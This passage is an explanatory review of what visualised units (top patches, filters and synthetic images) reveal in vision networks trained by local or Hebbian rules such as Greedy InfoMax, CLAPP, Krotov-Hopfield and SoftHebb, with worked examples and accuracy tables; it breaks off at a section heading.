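PFNet18 shows that object-like pictures don't require learned spatial filters. Its spatial filters are fixed, simple edge detectors, but it learns how to combine channels, which also determines what each filter in the next layer receives. After many layers, those combinations can respond to wheels or eyes. An object-like picture for a deep unit is therefore evidence about the whole path from the image to that unit, rather than the shape of the unit's own filter. Edge-like patches from PFNet18's first layer would provide little evidence about learning, because its designers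 put the edge filters there.

The choice of fixed filters affects accuracy. With 16 random filters instead of edge filters, PFNet18's accuracy on Flowers102 fell from 80.7% to 74.0%, about the same as ResNet18's. When Linse and colleagues let training adjust the edge filters, accuracy was 80.1%, so learning them did not help. They synthesised images only for ResNet18 and the edge-filter version, so we don't know whether a network with random spatial filters and learned combinations would produce equally recognisable objects.

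## What do top patches show in networks trained one layer or block at a time?

Löwe and colleagues and Illing and colleagues each trained networks in which no error signal travels from the last layer back to the first, and published figures of their top patches. In both figures, the patches are simple near the input and more like objects deeper in the network, much as Zeiler and Fergus described for end-to-end backpropagation. This pattern can develop without that error signal partly because the objective gives each layer or block its own task.

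### Picking out the right tile

*Greedy InfoMax* (Löwe, 2020) introduces the objective with an example from speech. Two short pieces of one recording share the speaker's voice and mood, and perhaps part of a word, while pieces of different recordings usually share much less. A network that can identify which pieces come from the same recording must have extracted some of what they share. This task, called contrastive prediction, also works for neighbouring parts of a photograph, which often share an object, a texture or the lighting.

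For images, Löwe and colleagues take a random 64 × 64 crop of an STL-10 photograph, convert it to grey and cut it into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping tiles. The network converts each tile into a list of numbers, z. Its task is to start from one tile, zₜ, and pick out the tile k rows further down from a set that also contains 16 randomly drawn tiles. Each candidate zⱼ gets the score

sⱼ = zⱼᵀ Wₖ zₜ

where Wₖ is a learned matrix, with a separate one for each distance k. The product Wₖzₜ acts as a prediction of the tile further down, and the score measures how well the candidate matches it. The tile directly below is never the target, because it shares half its pixels with the starting tile and the network could simply match those.

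The InfoNCE loss converts the 17 scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right tile:

loss = −log [ exp(s_right) / Σ exp(sⱼ) ]

If all the scores are equal, the right tile gets a probability of 1/17 and the loss is 2.83. If the right tile scores 3 and the others score 0, its probability is 20.1/36.1, or 0.56, and the loss falls to 0.59. Raising its score to 6 reduces the loss to 0.04.

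This objective suggests that the top patches might show things that extend across neighbouring tiles. Grass usually fills many neighbouring tiles, so a unit that responds to grass helps to pick the right one, while a unit that responds to a speck of dust in a single tile does not. End-to-end training with the same loss would reward the grass unit too, so finding one in a locally trained network is not evidence of anything special about local learning. The conversion to grey also rules out colour detectors under either kind of training.

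### Blocking the gradient

Contrastive predictive coding, or CPC, trains a whole network end to end with InfoNCE. Greedy InfoMax, the block-wise method of Löwe and colleagues, instead gives each of the three blocks of a ResNet-50 its own matrices and its own InfoNCE loss. Each block passes its activations unchanged to the next, but no gradient flows back between blocks. The blocks train at the same time, so the later ones learn from inputs that are still changing.

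The first block could in principle discard something the third block needs. Löwe's argument for why this mostly doesn't happen uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Lowering the InfoNCE loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between a block's outputs for nearby tiles. Since the block computes its output from its input, the output can't contain more information about a nearby tile than the input does. With m as the number of the block, this gives

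I(zₜᵐ, zₜ₊ₖᵐ) ≤ I(zₜᵐ, zₜ₊ₖᵐ⁻¹)

The left side is the information shared by the block's outputs for two tiles, and the right side is the information shared by its output for one tile and its input for the other. Raising the left side therefore also raises the right side, so the block has to preserve what nearby tiles have in common and can drop the rest.

Training a block on labels does less to preserve information than training it with InfoNCE. An early block trained by itself to name objects might keep only crude cues, such as a blue background for aeroplanes, and lose details that a deeper block could have used. This fits the earlier finding that greedy training lowers accuracy by about six points with labels but causes no measurable drop with InfoNCE.

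Greedy InfoMax's small lead over CPC on STL-10, 81.9% to 80.5% accuracy, means little because the standard deviation over four runs was 0.3 points for Greedy InfoMax and 3.1 for CPC. When Löwe and colleagues trained each block to completion before starting the next, accuracy was 79.8%, and the later blocks overfitted more. They tentatively suggest that the changing inputs in simultaneous training act as helpful noise.

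They also probed every layer of a smaller network trained on speech to see how well each identified the speaker. Each greedily trained layer improved on the one before. CPC had similar results at every depth, although its only loss was at the top. But the middle layers of the supervised network trained end to end did worse than those of a greedy supervised network.

This last result makes it harder to compare patches at matching depths. Suppose the third layer of a greedy network responds to wheels and the third layer of a supervised end-to-end network responds to curves. The two networks may detect different things, or the end-to-end network may just develop its wheel detectors in layer 5. Distinguishing these possibilities would require patches from all the layers of both networks.

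### Four patches per neuron

The Greedy InfoMax figure shows four patches for each of several neurons at three levels of the network. According to the caption, neurons "appear to extract increasingly semantic features". The main text makes the stronger claim that the figure demonstrates that later blocks focus on more abstract features.

There is little evidence for either statement. Löwe and colleagues do not explain how they chose the neurons, which images they searched or how they ranked the patches, so the neurons in the figure may not be typical. None of the three reviewers whose comments were published with the paper asked about the selection.

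The paper also has no matching figure for the untrained network or for CPC. The untrained network's probe accuracy of only 27.0% is good evidence that training changed the representation as a whole, but we can't tell from it whether the untrained units' patches would have looked less orderly.

A CPC figure would have been fairly easy to make. The code that Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling released as *Greedy InfoMax* trains the end-to-end CPC network if the user sets the number of blocks to one. The architecture, images and loss stay the same, and the same search could rank patches for both networks.

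Even if those two figures matched perfectly, we would learn little about strictly local learning. Greedy InfoMax stops the error signal from passing backward at only two points, so the units in its patch figure still come from shorter networks trained by backpropagation.

### From a loss to a synapse

Illing and colleagues go further with CLAPP (contrastive, local and predictive plasticity). Every layer has its own loss, and no error signal travels between layers or within them. The only outside signal is a broadcast factor.

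They describe the task in terms of eye movements. While the eye fixates on something, what it sees next is closely related to what it just saw. After a saccade, a rapid jump of the gaze, it may see something unrelated. In training, a second tile from the same photograph represents continued fixation, and a tile from another photograph represents what the eye sees after a saccade.

Let c be a layer's activity a moment ago and z its activity now. Connections within the layer, with weights B, turn c into a prediction p = Bc. The score is

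u = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + …

and it should be high during fixation and low after a saccade. With y = +1 for fixation and y = −1 for a saccade, the layer's loss is

L = max(0, 1 − y·u)

This is a hinge loss. It reaches zero once the score is above 1 during fixation or below −1 after a saccade, and learning then stops for that tile. The hinge loss needs only the present tile and the one before, whereas InfoNCE compares the right tile with 16 others at once and so needs all of them available.

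Gradient descent on this loss gives the learning rule. Neuron j adds up its inputs, aⱼ = Σ Wⱼᵢxᵢ, and its activity is zⱼ = ρ(aⱼ), where ρ is a function such as ReLU. As long as the loss is above zero, the chain rule gives

−∂L/∂Wⱼᵢ = y · ∂u/∂Wⱼᵢ = y · pⱼ · ρ′(aⱼ) · xᵢ

So each weight changes by

ΔWⱼᵢ = η · γ · pⱼ · ρ′(aⱼ)xᵢ

where η is the step size, and γ equals y while the loss is positive and 0 otherwise.

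The first factor, γ, is the broadcast signal. The second, pⱼ, is the prediction for this particular neuron. Illing and colleagues call it a dendritic prediction and suggest that it arrives at the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input. The last factor, the Hebbian part, combines the activity of the sending neuron, xᵢ, with the state of the receiving neuron, ρ′, which for ReLU is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. No factor contains the weights of a higher layer, so the weight transport problem doesn't arise. The prediction weights follow a simpler Hebbian rule, ΔBⱼₖ = η · γ · zⱼ · cₖ.

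(The derivation treats c as fixed. The same weights W produced c a moment earlier, which adds a second term of the same form to the full gradient.)

For a worked example, take two active ReLU neurons that receive one input, x = 2, through weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Their activities are 1 and 0.5. If the predictions are 0.6 and −0.4, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With η = 0.1, one update gives:

| | Fixation | After a saccade |
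|---|---|---|
| Loss before the update | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Change in the first weight | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Change in the second weight | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| New activities | 1.24 and 0.34 | 0.76 and 0.66 |
| New score | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| New loss | 0.39 | 1.19 |

The inputs, activities and predictions are the same in both columns, so only the broadcast factor determines whether the neurons move towards the prediction or away from it. The loss is more than twice as large after the saccade, but the changes are the same size because the rule uses only the sign of y and whether the loss has reached zero.

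### Grass, vehicles and an untrained control

Each of the encoder's six layers learns by this rule alone. Neurons in layer 1 respond to gratings and uniform areas, and those in layer 6 respond to object parts. Illing and colleagues found an intermediate stage in layer 3, where some of their randomly chosen neurons respond to grass and others to parts of vehicles.

A version of the CLAPP figure made for an encoder with random weights showed no clear hierarchy. If widening receptive fields alone produced the hierarchy, it should have appeared in this control too. This control and the random choice of neurons make the CLAPP figure much better evidence than the Greedy InfoMax figure.

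The viewer still knows which set of pictures is which when comparing them. A reader who expects a hierarchy may find one in a row of six or seven themes, and may give up sooner on the random rows. To check for this bias, researchers could shuffle the rows, remove the labels and ask people to guess which layer each row came from. If the trained encoder's hierarchy is real, people should guess better on its rows than on the random ones.

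Illing and colleagues may have ranked the tiles by each unit's average activation over all positions in a tile, since their loss uses the same average. That ranking would favour gratings and grass.

The control shows that training produced the hierarchy, but not which part of training did, because the untrained encoder has had no contrastive loss, photographs or Hebbian-like updates. The loss might also explain the patches of grass and vehicle parts, since both often extend across neighbouring tiles. To attribute the patches to the update rule, we would need to compare this encoder with one trained on the same images with a similar loss but a different rule.

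### The figure nobody made

Illing and colleagues did train such encoders. On STL-10, linear probes gave the following accuracies for the six-layer architecture:

| Training | How far the error travels back | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CPC | Through all six layers | 81.1% |
| Greedy InfoMax, three blocks | Within a block | 78.3% |
| Greedy InfoMax, layer by layer | Within a layer | 75.6% |
| CLAPP | Nowhere | 73.6% |
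| Supervised | Through all six layers | 73.2% |
| Untrained | No training | 21.8% |

The CLAPP paper includes patches only for CLAPP and the untrained encoder, and Löwe and colleagues published patches only for Greedy InfoMax. Since neither paper includes matching patches from a network trained with end-to-end backpropagation, the patches can't show that local learning and backpropagation produce equivalent units.

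Sending the error back through one layer instead of six lowers accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and moving from layer-wise InfoNCE to CLAPP lowers it by another 2.0. With CLAPP's encoder, the error rate is 26.4%, about 40% higher than the 18.9% for CPC. The CLAPP figure shows no sign of this gap, so a reader who saw only the patches could easily conclude that little had been lost.

Löwe and colleagues found the reverse of the order in the first two rows with their ResNet-50, where three blocks did at least as well as one. So whether greedy training matches end-to-end training depends on the network as well as the loss. Mansur and Zylberberg report that it also depends on layer width.

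CLAPP matches the supervised encoder's accuracy of about 73% on STL-10, but it could learn from the dataset's 100,000 unlabelled images, while supervised training had only the 5,000 labelled ones. With such different training data, the two encoders could easily have very different units despite their similar accuracy.

Adding a row of CPC patches would help, but a small sample might still miss a large difference. Suppose 60% of the units in the last layer of the CPC encoder respond to recognisable object parts, compared with 40% in the CLAPP encoder. If we draw six units at random from each, the CLAPP row will contain at least as many object-part units as the CPC row about a third of the time. We would need dozens of units from each encoder to detect a difference of this size reliably, and we should preferably judge them without knowing which encoder they came from.

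Patches from the networks in the two middle rows of the table would also be useful. If object parts became rarer as the path of the error got shorter, that would be better evidence that path length has an effect than a single difference between CPC and CLAPP, which also differ in their loss.

### When a local update equals a backpropagated one

Zihan, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* that, under certain conditions, a CLAPP-like rule changes every weight exactly as backpropagation from the last layer would. If two networks, one trained with each method, started from the same weights and these conditions continued to hold, they would end up with identical units and therefore identical top patches.

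The proof concerns linear networks, which have no ReLU. Let R be the product of all the weight matrices above layer l, so that the last layer's activity is Rz, where z is the activity of layer l. The past activity c of layer l likewise becomes Rc at the top. If the last layer scores a prediction with a matrix B, its score is

(Rz)ᵀ B (Rc) = zᵀ (RᵀBR) c

The right side contains only the activities of layer l and one matrix. So if layer l's own prediction matrix equals RᵀBR, the layer gets the same score as the last layer without receiving any signal from the layers above, and the gradients match too.

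The layer also has to learn that matrix. Zihan and colleagues show that it will if the prediction weights are always optimal and every weight matrix is orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it only rotates or reflects the activity. This means that no layer loses information and every layer has the same number of neurons.

Real encoders don't meet these conditions. In simulations with handwritten digits, removing the conditions made the local and backpropagated updates less similar, especially in the early layers. Top patches might therefore also differ most near the input, but this is far from certain, because quite different training paths can produce similar filters, and early layers tend to learn edges and simple textures under many objectives.

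The theory also led to a better rule. The original CLAPP averages over all positions in the feature map, although the gradient from backpropagation differs from place to place. Zihan and colleagues therefore use separate prediction matrices for different regions of the map, and call the result CLAPP++. Another version also sends the activity of the last layer directly to every earlier one, where it helps to form the prediction. They trained the same six-layer architecture as Illing and colleagues:

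| Encoder | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, same matrix everywhere | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| Local, separate matrices (CLAPP++) | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Local, separate matrices and top-layer feedback | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| End-to-end, CLAPP++ loss | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| End-to-end, InfoNCE | 82.0% | 80.7% |

Zihan and colleagues conclude that local learning now performs as well as comparable end-to-end training. That seems right for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny ImageNet, where the best local rule scored 37.8% and the two end-to-end encoders scored 37.6% and 36.8%. On STL-10, the best local rule is still 0.7 points behind end-to-end training with the same loss, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This gap is small compared with the 7.5 points between CLAPP and CPC in the earlier study.

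They compare accuracies and gradients, but not top patches. If someone published patches from CLAPP++, comparing them with the 2021 figure would be misleading, because the new encoders learned from altered copies of whole images rather than 16-pixel tiles. Their patches might look more like objects for that reason alone. The right comparison would be with the end-to-end encoders in the same table.

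Two of their failed experiments would also be useful for testing top patches. They kept CLAPP's loss at the last layer but replaced backpropagation with two methods that approximate its updates. With backpropagation, a linear probe on the encoder reached 78.4% accuracy on STL-10. Sending the error to each layer through fixed random weights reduced this to 52.3%. Predictive coding, in which the neurons' activities adjust to reduce prediction errors before the weights change, gave only 36.8%. The encoders have the same architecture and nearly the same objective. If their top patches looked equally orderly, we would know that we can't use top patches to detect even a very large failure of learning.

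### A matched pair of pictures

*A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) shows pictures of weights rather than top patches. Its method searches for local rules and writes them as formulas. One test used a self-supervised task on handwritten digits and a network with three fully connected layers. Each first-layer neuron has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be printed as a 28 × 28 image, and a figure shows the images from backpropagation beside those from the discovered rule.

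An image of a first-layer neuron's weights also shows the input of fixed norm that excites the neuron most, before any nonlinearity. Such images are therefore closely related to top patches, but they don't depend on which set of images is searched. They can't be made in the same way for deeper layers, where a hierarchy would have to appear.

The test also includes a control in which backpropagation trains only the last layer and the first two keep their starting weights. The average loss was 22.5 for this control, 17.1 for the local rule and 5.5 for full backpropagation. Training the early layers with the local rule therefore helped, but closed only about a third of the gap between the control and full backpropagation. This matters when judging any structure in the rule's first-layer weights, because a filter can look well organised and still contribute much less to the task than one trained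 by backpropagation.

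## What do units learn under Hebbian rules that use no error signal?

CLAPP's update has a Hebbian part, but a loss determines when that part acts and in which direction. Purely Hebbian rules have no explicit loss, so what a unit learns depends on the images and on how the units in a layer compete.

### Why plain Hebbian units learn the same pattern

Suppose a linear unit receives two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, so its activity is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Measured from their means, let each pixel have an average square of 1, and let the average product of the two be 0.8. The plain Hebbian rule changes each weight by η·x·y, which on average gives

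Δw₁ = η(w₁ + 0.8w₂)

Δw₂ = η(0.8w₁ + w₂)

Now take two units with opposite starting points and η = 0.1:

| Updates | Unit A | Unit B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 1.0) | 90° |
| 5 | (1.7, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.7) | 52° |
| 10 | (3.2, 2.0) | (2.0, 3.2) | 26° |
| 20 | (14.4, 13.0) | (13.0, 14.4) | 6° |

The weights of both units grow without limit and turn towards (1, 1), the direction in which the inputs vary most. For patches of photographs, this direction corresponds to roughly uniform brightness.

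Weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit. Oja's rule, Δw = ηy(x − yw), and Grossberg's instar rule, Δw = ηy(x − w), both subtract part of the weight whenever the unit is active. But neither rule depends on the other units, so all the units in a layer can still learn the same pattern.

Competition makes the units differ. In a hard winner-take-all layer, only the unit that responds most strongly to a patch changes its weights. With the instar rule, the winner's weights move towards the patch, so they approach an average of the patches that unit wins. Miconi (2021), in *Hebbian Learning with Gradients*, cites a proof that this is essentially k-means clustering, which divides data into k groups and represents each group by its average.

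Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a three-layer network with and without competition. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a linear classifier on the network's features reached 74.8% with hard winner-take-all competition and 19.9% without competition. Competition may not account for the whole gap, because they whitened the images only for the hard winner-take-all networks. Whitening removes the correlations between pixels, so in the example above it would replace the 0.8 with 0, and the two units would no longer turn towards each other.

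### Pushing the runner-up away

Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, added a penalty for coming close to winning. In the original version, each unit inhibits all the others until only a few remain active. A unit whose final activity exceeds a threshold moves towards the input, and one that is active but below the threshold moves away from it. Waiting for the activities to settle is slow, so in practice they rank the units by their input and use

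Δw = η·g·(v − (w·v)w)

where v is the input. The factor g is 1 for the top-ranked unit, a small negative number −Δ for the unit at one chosen lower rank, such as second, and 0 for the rest. The negative case is anti-Hebbian learning.

The second term in the brackets is the weight decay. Multiplying both sides by w shows what it does to the length of the weight vector:

w·Δw = η·g·(w·v)(1 − ‖w‖²)

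When g and w·v are positive, the weights grow if their length is below 1 and shrink if it is above 1. The anti-Hebbian updates work against this, but they are small enough that the weights still settle at a length of 1. (For their main experiment, Krotov and Hopfield measured length with fourth powers instead of squares, to give large weights more influence.)

In one experiment, 2,000 fully connected units learned from handwritten digits without labels. The units were then frozen, and a classifier trained on their outputs misclassified 1.52% of the test set. A network of the same size trained end to end misclassified about 1.5%.

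Each unit has one weight per pixel, so Krotov and Hopfield's figure shows the weights of 20 randomly chosen units directly as images. Some resemble digits, but they aren't copies of training images. The weights in the figure range from −0.48 to 0.585, although no pixel in the data is negative. The units therefore respond to the absence of ink in some places as well as its presence in others, which Krotov and Hopfield attribute to the anti-Hebbian term.

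Top patches would show this less clearly, because a pixel with no ink could have a negative weight or a zero weight. A region that stays blank across many top patches suggests negative weights, but only if other digits often have ink there.

Competition of this kind doesn't always prevent duplicates. *Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites* describes a variant of the rule in which several units win at once, and reports that multiple neurons still became tuned to the same feature. The paper suggests that this happens because every winner's weights move towards the whole input, even if another winner already represents part of it.

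### Oriented units and colour units

Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019), in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, adapted this rule to convolutional layers. They cut images into small overlapping patches, shuffled the patches, and trained a layer on them as if each were a separate image. They then used the learned weights as convolutional filters.

Unlike the usual kind, their layer scales every patch to length 1 before applying the filter, so the result is the cosine of the angle between patch and filter, and high-contrast patches lose their usual advantage in the ranking. After applying ReLU, the layer also raises the result to a high power, 40 in one network. At that power, a cosine of 1 gives an output of 1, 0.95 gives 0.13, and 0.8 gives about 0.0001. Such a unit outputs almost nothing except for close matches, so its top patches would account for much more of its total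 output than those of an ordinary ReLU unit.

Grinberg and colleagues displayed the filters directly. Most are black and white and respond to spots, corners, oriented edges or the ends of bars. Others respond to colour and have less preference for orientation. This split appeared on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Grinberg and colleagues compare it to the primary visual cortex of primates, where cells that respond to orientation and cells that respond to colour tend to occupy different regions.

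This split is probably not specific to Hebbian learning, since Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found similar filters in every vision model they had examined. Miconi's Hebbian network, which used a different rule and whitened images, also learned greyscale edge filters, colour-contrast filters and flat patches of colour. The simplest explanation is that the statistics of photographs lead many update rules to produce such filters.

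Grinberg and colleagues observe that their Hebbian filters look much smoother than filters learned by backpropagation. They print filters from AlexNet and ResNet-18 for comparison, but acknowledge that those networks are much deeper and learned from full-size images. A fairer comparison would use filters from the small end-to-end networks that they trained as accuracy baselines. The simplest of these had an error rate of 27.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 27.8% for the Hebbian version. The gap was wider on the small ImageNet images, at 79.7% compared with 84.1%.

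The filter images also use black for both zero and negative weights, so readers can't tell from them which colours or positions suppress a unit.

### Larger features that are no more complex

Testing whether Hebbian units build complex features out of simple ones requires more than one layer. Miconi stacked three convolutional layers with 100, 196 and 400 units, whose receptive fields are 5, 10 and 20 pixels wide. At each position, only the winning unit learns and passes a 1 to the next layer.

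The software computes the updates as gradients, but no error passes between layers. Each layer has an artificial loss whose gradient equals the Hebbian update. For example, if y = wx, the derivative of ½y² with respect to w is xy.

Miconi printed the first-layer weights directly. For a deeper unit, he summed the pictures of the units below it, each multiplied by its connecting weight and placed at the right position. The resulting pictures are approximate, because the sum leaves out pooling, and they are neither real patches nor optimised images.

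Units in the second and third layers combined small edge detectors into larger edge detectors and blurry blobs, rather than more complex shapes. A linear classifier also did worse on each successive layer, which makes sense if the later layers mostly repeat the first layer's information with less precise positions.

Miconi then made two changes above the first layer. The first was to let more than one unit at a position pass a signal forward, while still letting only the winner learn. This "triangle" activation subtracts the average over all units at a position and sets negative results to zero. Activations of 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 2, so they become 3, 1, 0 and 0, whereas winner-take-all would give 1, 0, 0 and 0. The second change was to remove a random 99% of the connections before training, which leaves a second-layer unit with about 9 connections instead of 900.

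The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, untrained | 43.3% | 21.1% | 10.6% |
| Original, trained | 49.9% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| Triangle and pruning, untrained | 52.4% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Triangle and pruning, trained | 58.6% | 64.2% | 64.6% |

The two changes raised the trained network's accuracy by 30 points, but most of that gain doesn't depend on learning. With random weights, the changed network reached 56.3% accuracy, and Hebbian training added only about eight points.

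The large edge detectors disappeared from the pictures, and Miconi found the new features difficult to interpret. So the network with the more readable units was much worse at classification. The new features may look irregular because random pruning left each unit only a few inputs to combine, rather than because of learning. Pictures from the pruned network before training would help to determine whether pruning or learning is responsible.

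### SoftHebb: every unit learns, but only one moves closer

In SoftHebb, the method of Journé and colleagues, all units take part in the competition. Let uₖ be the total weighted input of unit k. A softmax turns these inputs into shares that add up to 1:

yₖ = exp(uₖ/τ) / Σ exp(uₗ/τ)

The temperature τ sets how soft the competition is. At a very low temperature, the winner's share is almost 1, which is close to hard winner-take-all. The weight from input i to unit k changes by

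Δwᵢₖ = η·yₖ·(xᵢ − uₖwᵢₖ)

for the winner, and by the negative of this for every other unit. Krotov and Hopfield push away only one unit per input, but SoftHebb pushes away all the losers, each in proportion to its share.

For example, suppose two units have total inputs u = (2, 1), and each has a weight of 0.2 from an input x = 1. With τ = 1 and η = 0.1:

| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Total input u | 2 | 1 |
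| Share y | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| x − u·w | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| η·y·(x − u·w) | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Change in the weight | +0.044 | −0.022 |
| New weight | 0.244 | 0.178 |

Without the sign flip, both weights would rise and the two units would become more alike. At τ = 0.25, the losing unit's share would be only 0.018 and its weight would barely move.

The decay term normally pulls the length of a unit's weights towards 1, as in the calculation for Krotov and Hopfield, but the flip reverses that pull for a losing unit with positive input. This may be why some SoftHebb units end up with other lengths. Journé and colleagues did not see such units with hard winner-take-all. Accuracy was highest at temperatures near 1, where some units had weights of length 1 and others did not.

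They compared several ways to set the filters of a network with one convolutional layer, again on CIFAR-10:

| First-layer filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard winner-take-all | 62.7% |
| Random | 63.9% |
| SoftHebb | 71.1% |
| Backpropagation | 72.4% |

The hard winner-take-all filters performed slightly worse than random ones, even though they are tidy, striped edge detectors that would look like successful learning in a figure.

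### How accurate the deeper networks are

The full SoftHebb networks have three to five convolutional layers, each with four times as many units as the one before. The method trains every layer without labels, in a single pass through the images, and then backpropagation trains a linear classifier on the last one. In 2022 the accuracies were:

| Dataset | SoftHebb | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
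| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| STL-10 | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| ImageNette (a small part of ImageNet) | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet | 27.3% | Not run |

The same architecture with random weights reached 68.2% on STL-10 and 14.0% on ImageNet, so the filters learned something useful. SoftHebb, like CLAPP, also learned from the unlabelled photographs, so its lead on STL-10 doesn't show that it is the better rule.

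The networks in the two columns have the same layers but different activation functions. SoftHebb uses a version of the triangle activation. The backpropagation networks use ReLU because Journé and colleagues found that the triangle made them perform worse. When they gave SoftHebb a ReLU without retuning its other settings, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.3% to 70.7%.

### Two kinds of picture of SoftHebb units

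Most of the unit pictures in the SoftHebb paper are synthetic. Journé and colleagues made them by activation maximisation of each unit's total weighted input, with the image norm fixed at 1. They checked that different starting points led to the same image and that the first-layer images matched the filters. They show all the first-layer units and 250 randomly chosen units from each later layer.

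The images for deeper units showed mixtures of striped filters, along with other shapes and textures. They seem to become more complex with depth, but Journé and colleagues say each one is difficult to interpret precisely. We can't usefully compare these images with the real patches from CLAPP or Greedy InfoMax, because the two visualization methods would give different pictures even for identical units.

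A smaller figure in the paper, made with the method of Illing and colleagues, shows the STL-10 images and patches that most strongly activate five randomly chosen units in layer 1 and five in layer 4. The layer 1 patches are tiny and simple and come from all kinds of objects. The layer 4 patches are larger and more complex, and seem specific to certain types of object.

The difference in size comes entirely from the architecture. By the receptive-field formula, a SoftHebb unit's field is 5 pixels wide in layer 1 and 54 in layer 4, more than half the width of an STL-10 photograph. CLAPP's tiles are 16 pixels wide, so more recognisable objects in SoftHebb's patches would not show that its rule learns more object-like features.

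An appendix repeats the figure for an untrained network, which has the same receptive fields. This is the right control, but Journé and colleagues leave readers to judge the difference by eye. The sample is also very small, with only five of the 6,144 units in layer 4, or less than 0.1%.

When units compete, their top patches can be ranked by total input or by activation after competition, and the two rankings can differ. For example, a unit's total input might be 8 on one patch, where the layer's average is 6, and 5 on another, where the average is 1. The first patch ranks higher by total input, but the triangle activation subtracts the layer's average, giving 2 and 4, so the second then ranks higher. Ranking by total input shows what matches the unit's filter, while ranking by activation shows what the unit responds to more than its neighbours do. Journé and colleagues specify that their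 synthetic images maximise total input, but not which value they used to rank the real patches.

### A matched figure, with one preprocessing difference

Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón wanted to make hard winner-take-all work in deeper networks. Their best version uses SoftHebb's three-layer architecture and adds inhibition between neighbouring positions. It also uses the BCM rule, named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro:

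Δw = η·x·y·(y − θ)

The threshold θ follows the unit's average squared activity. If θ is 2, an activity of 3 strengthens the weight by 3ηx, and an activity of 1 weakens it by ηx. A unit that is often very active gets a higher threshold, which keeps its weights from growing without limit.

This network averaged 75.2% on CIFAR-10 over the second half of the classifier's training, the same as a network with the same architecture trained by backpropagation. However, the backpropagation network had only 20 passes through the data, and its best score in a single run was 77.7%, well below the 84.0% that Journé and colleagues reported for this architecture.

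They also synthesised images for the first 25 units in each layer of four networks, including the one trained by backpropagation. A side-by-side figure like this is what the CLAPP and Greedy InfoMax papers lack. The descriptions of the third layer, with each network's best accuracy in the main comparison, are:

| Network | Synthetic images in layer 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hard winner-take-all design | Defined shapes | 59.7% |
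| Improved hard winner-take-all | Sparse but organised patterns | 76.0% |
| Backpropagation | Regular grids | 77.7% |
| SoftHebb | Scattered points of colour, like noise | 79.2% |

The most accurate network had the least readable images, while the least accurate one had clear shapes. This is another case in which readable images did not indicate useful features, but the earlier design also has far fewer units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

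Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón attribute the grids to backpropagation's systematic optimisation for classification. But gradient ascent through pooling layers can produce checkerboards by itself, so images from an untrained copy of the network would help test this explanation. Whitening also complicates comparisons with the two hard winner-take-all networks, which learned from whitened images. It changes the balance between coarse and fine detail in the input, and therefore what an image optimised for that input looks like. The comparison between SoftHebb and backpropagation avoids this problem because neither network learned from whitened images.

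### Giving each position its own weights

Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Locality and weight sharing shape Hebbian principal-component learning*, tested Hebbian learning in a locally connected network, which does not share filters across positions. Each of its 20,000 units has its own weights for one 5 × 5 region of the image. They also put a similar Hebbian rule into two existing convolutional networks, including SoftHebb's.

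In the convolutional version, the rule is

Δwⱼ ∝ zⱼ(p − Σ zₖwₖ)

where p is the input patch and zₖ is the activity of unit k. The sum is the layer's own reconstruction of the patch, so the units learn only from the part that the layer doesn't yet reproduce. This addresses the suspected cause of the duplicates in the pyramidal-neuron study, where every winner moved towards the whole input.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
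|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52.7% |
| Locally connected | 60.6% |
| Convolutional, SoftHebb architecture | 76.6% |
| SoftHebb itself, reproduced | 77.2–79.2% |

The range in the last row comes from two training schedules. Neither reached the published 80.3%, which Inoue and colleagues still list as the best result for a Hebbian convolutional network of this kind.

Several differences besides weight sharing could contribute to the 16-point gap. The locally connected network has one layer of learned features and the convolutional one has three, and they also differ in preprocessing and in the classifier on top. Inoue and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate these effects, but they did rule out the total number of weights as the explanation. When they shrank the locally connected network to match the convolutional ones, its accuracy fell only to 59.2%.

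The pictures can't show whether a hierarchy needs shared weights either, because the locally connected network has only one layer. For that network, the figure shows the filters of 25 units at different positions, which contain small mixtures of colour and fine local contrast. For the convolutional network, it shows images synthesised by activation maximisation, which go from coarse blocks of colour in the first layer to scattered fine detail in the third.

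Top patches would also mean something different in a locally connected network. A convolutional unit's top patches can come from anywhere in an image, but a locally connected unit's patches always come from the same region. If photographs tend to have sky at the top, a unit near the top edge could have sky in most of its top patches only because of its position. A fair comparison would take the convolutional unit's patches from that same region.

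### Adding labels without sending errors back

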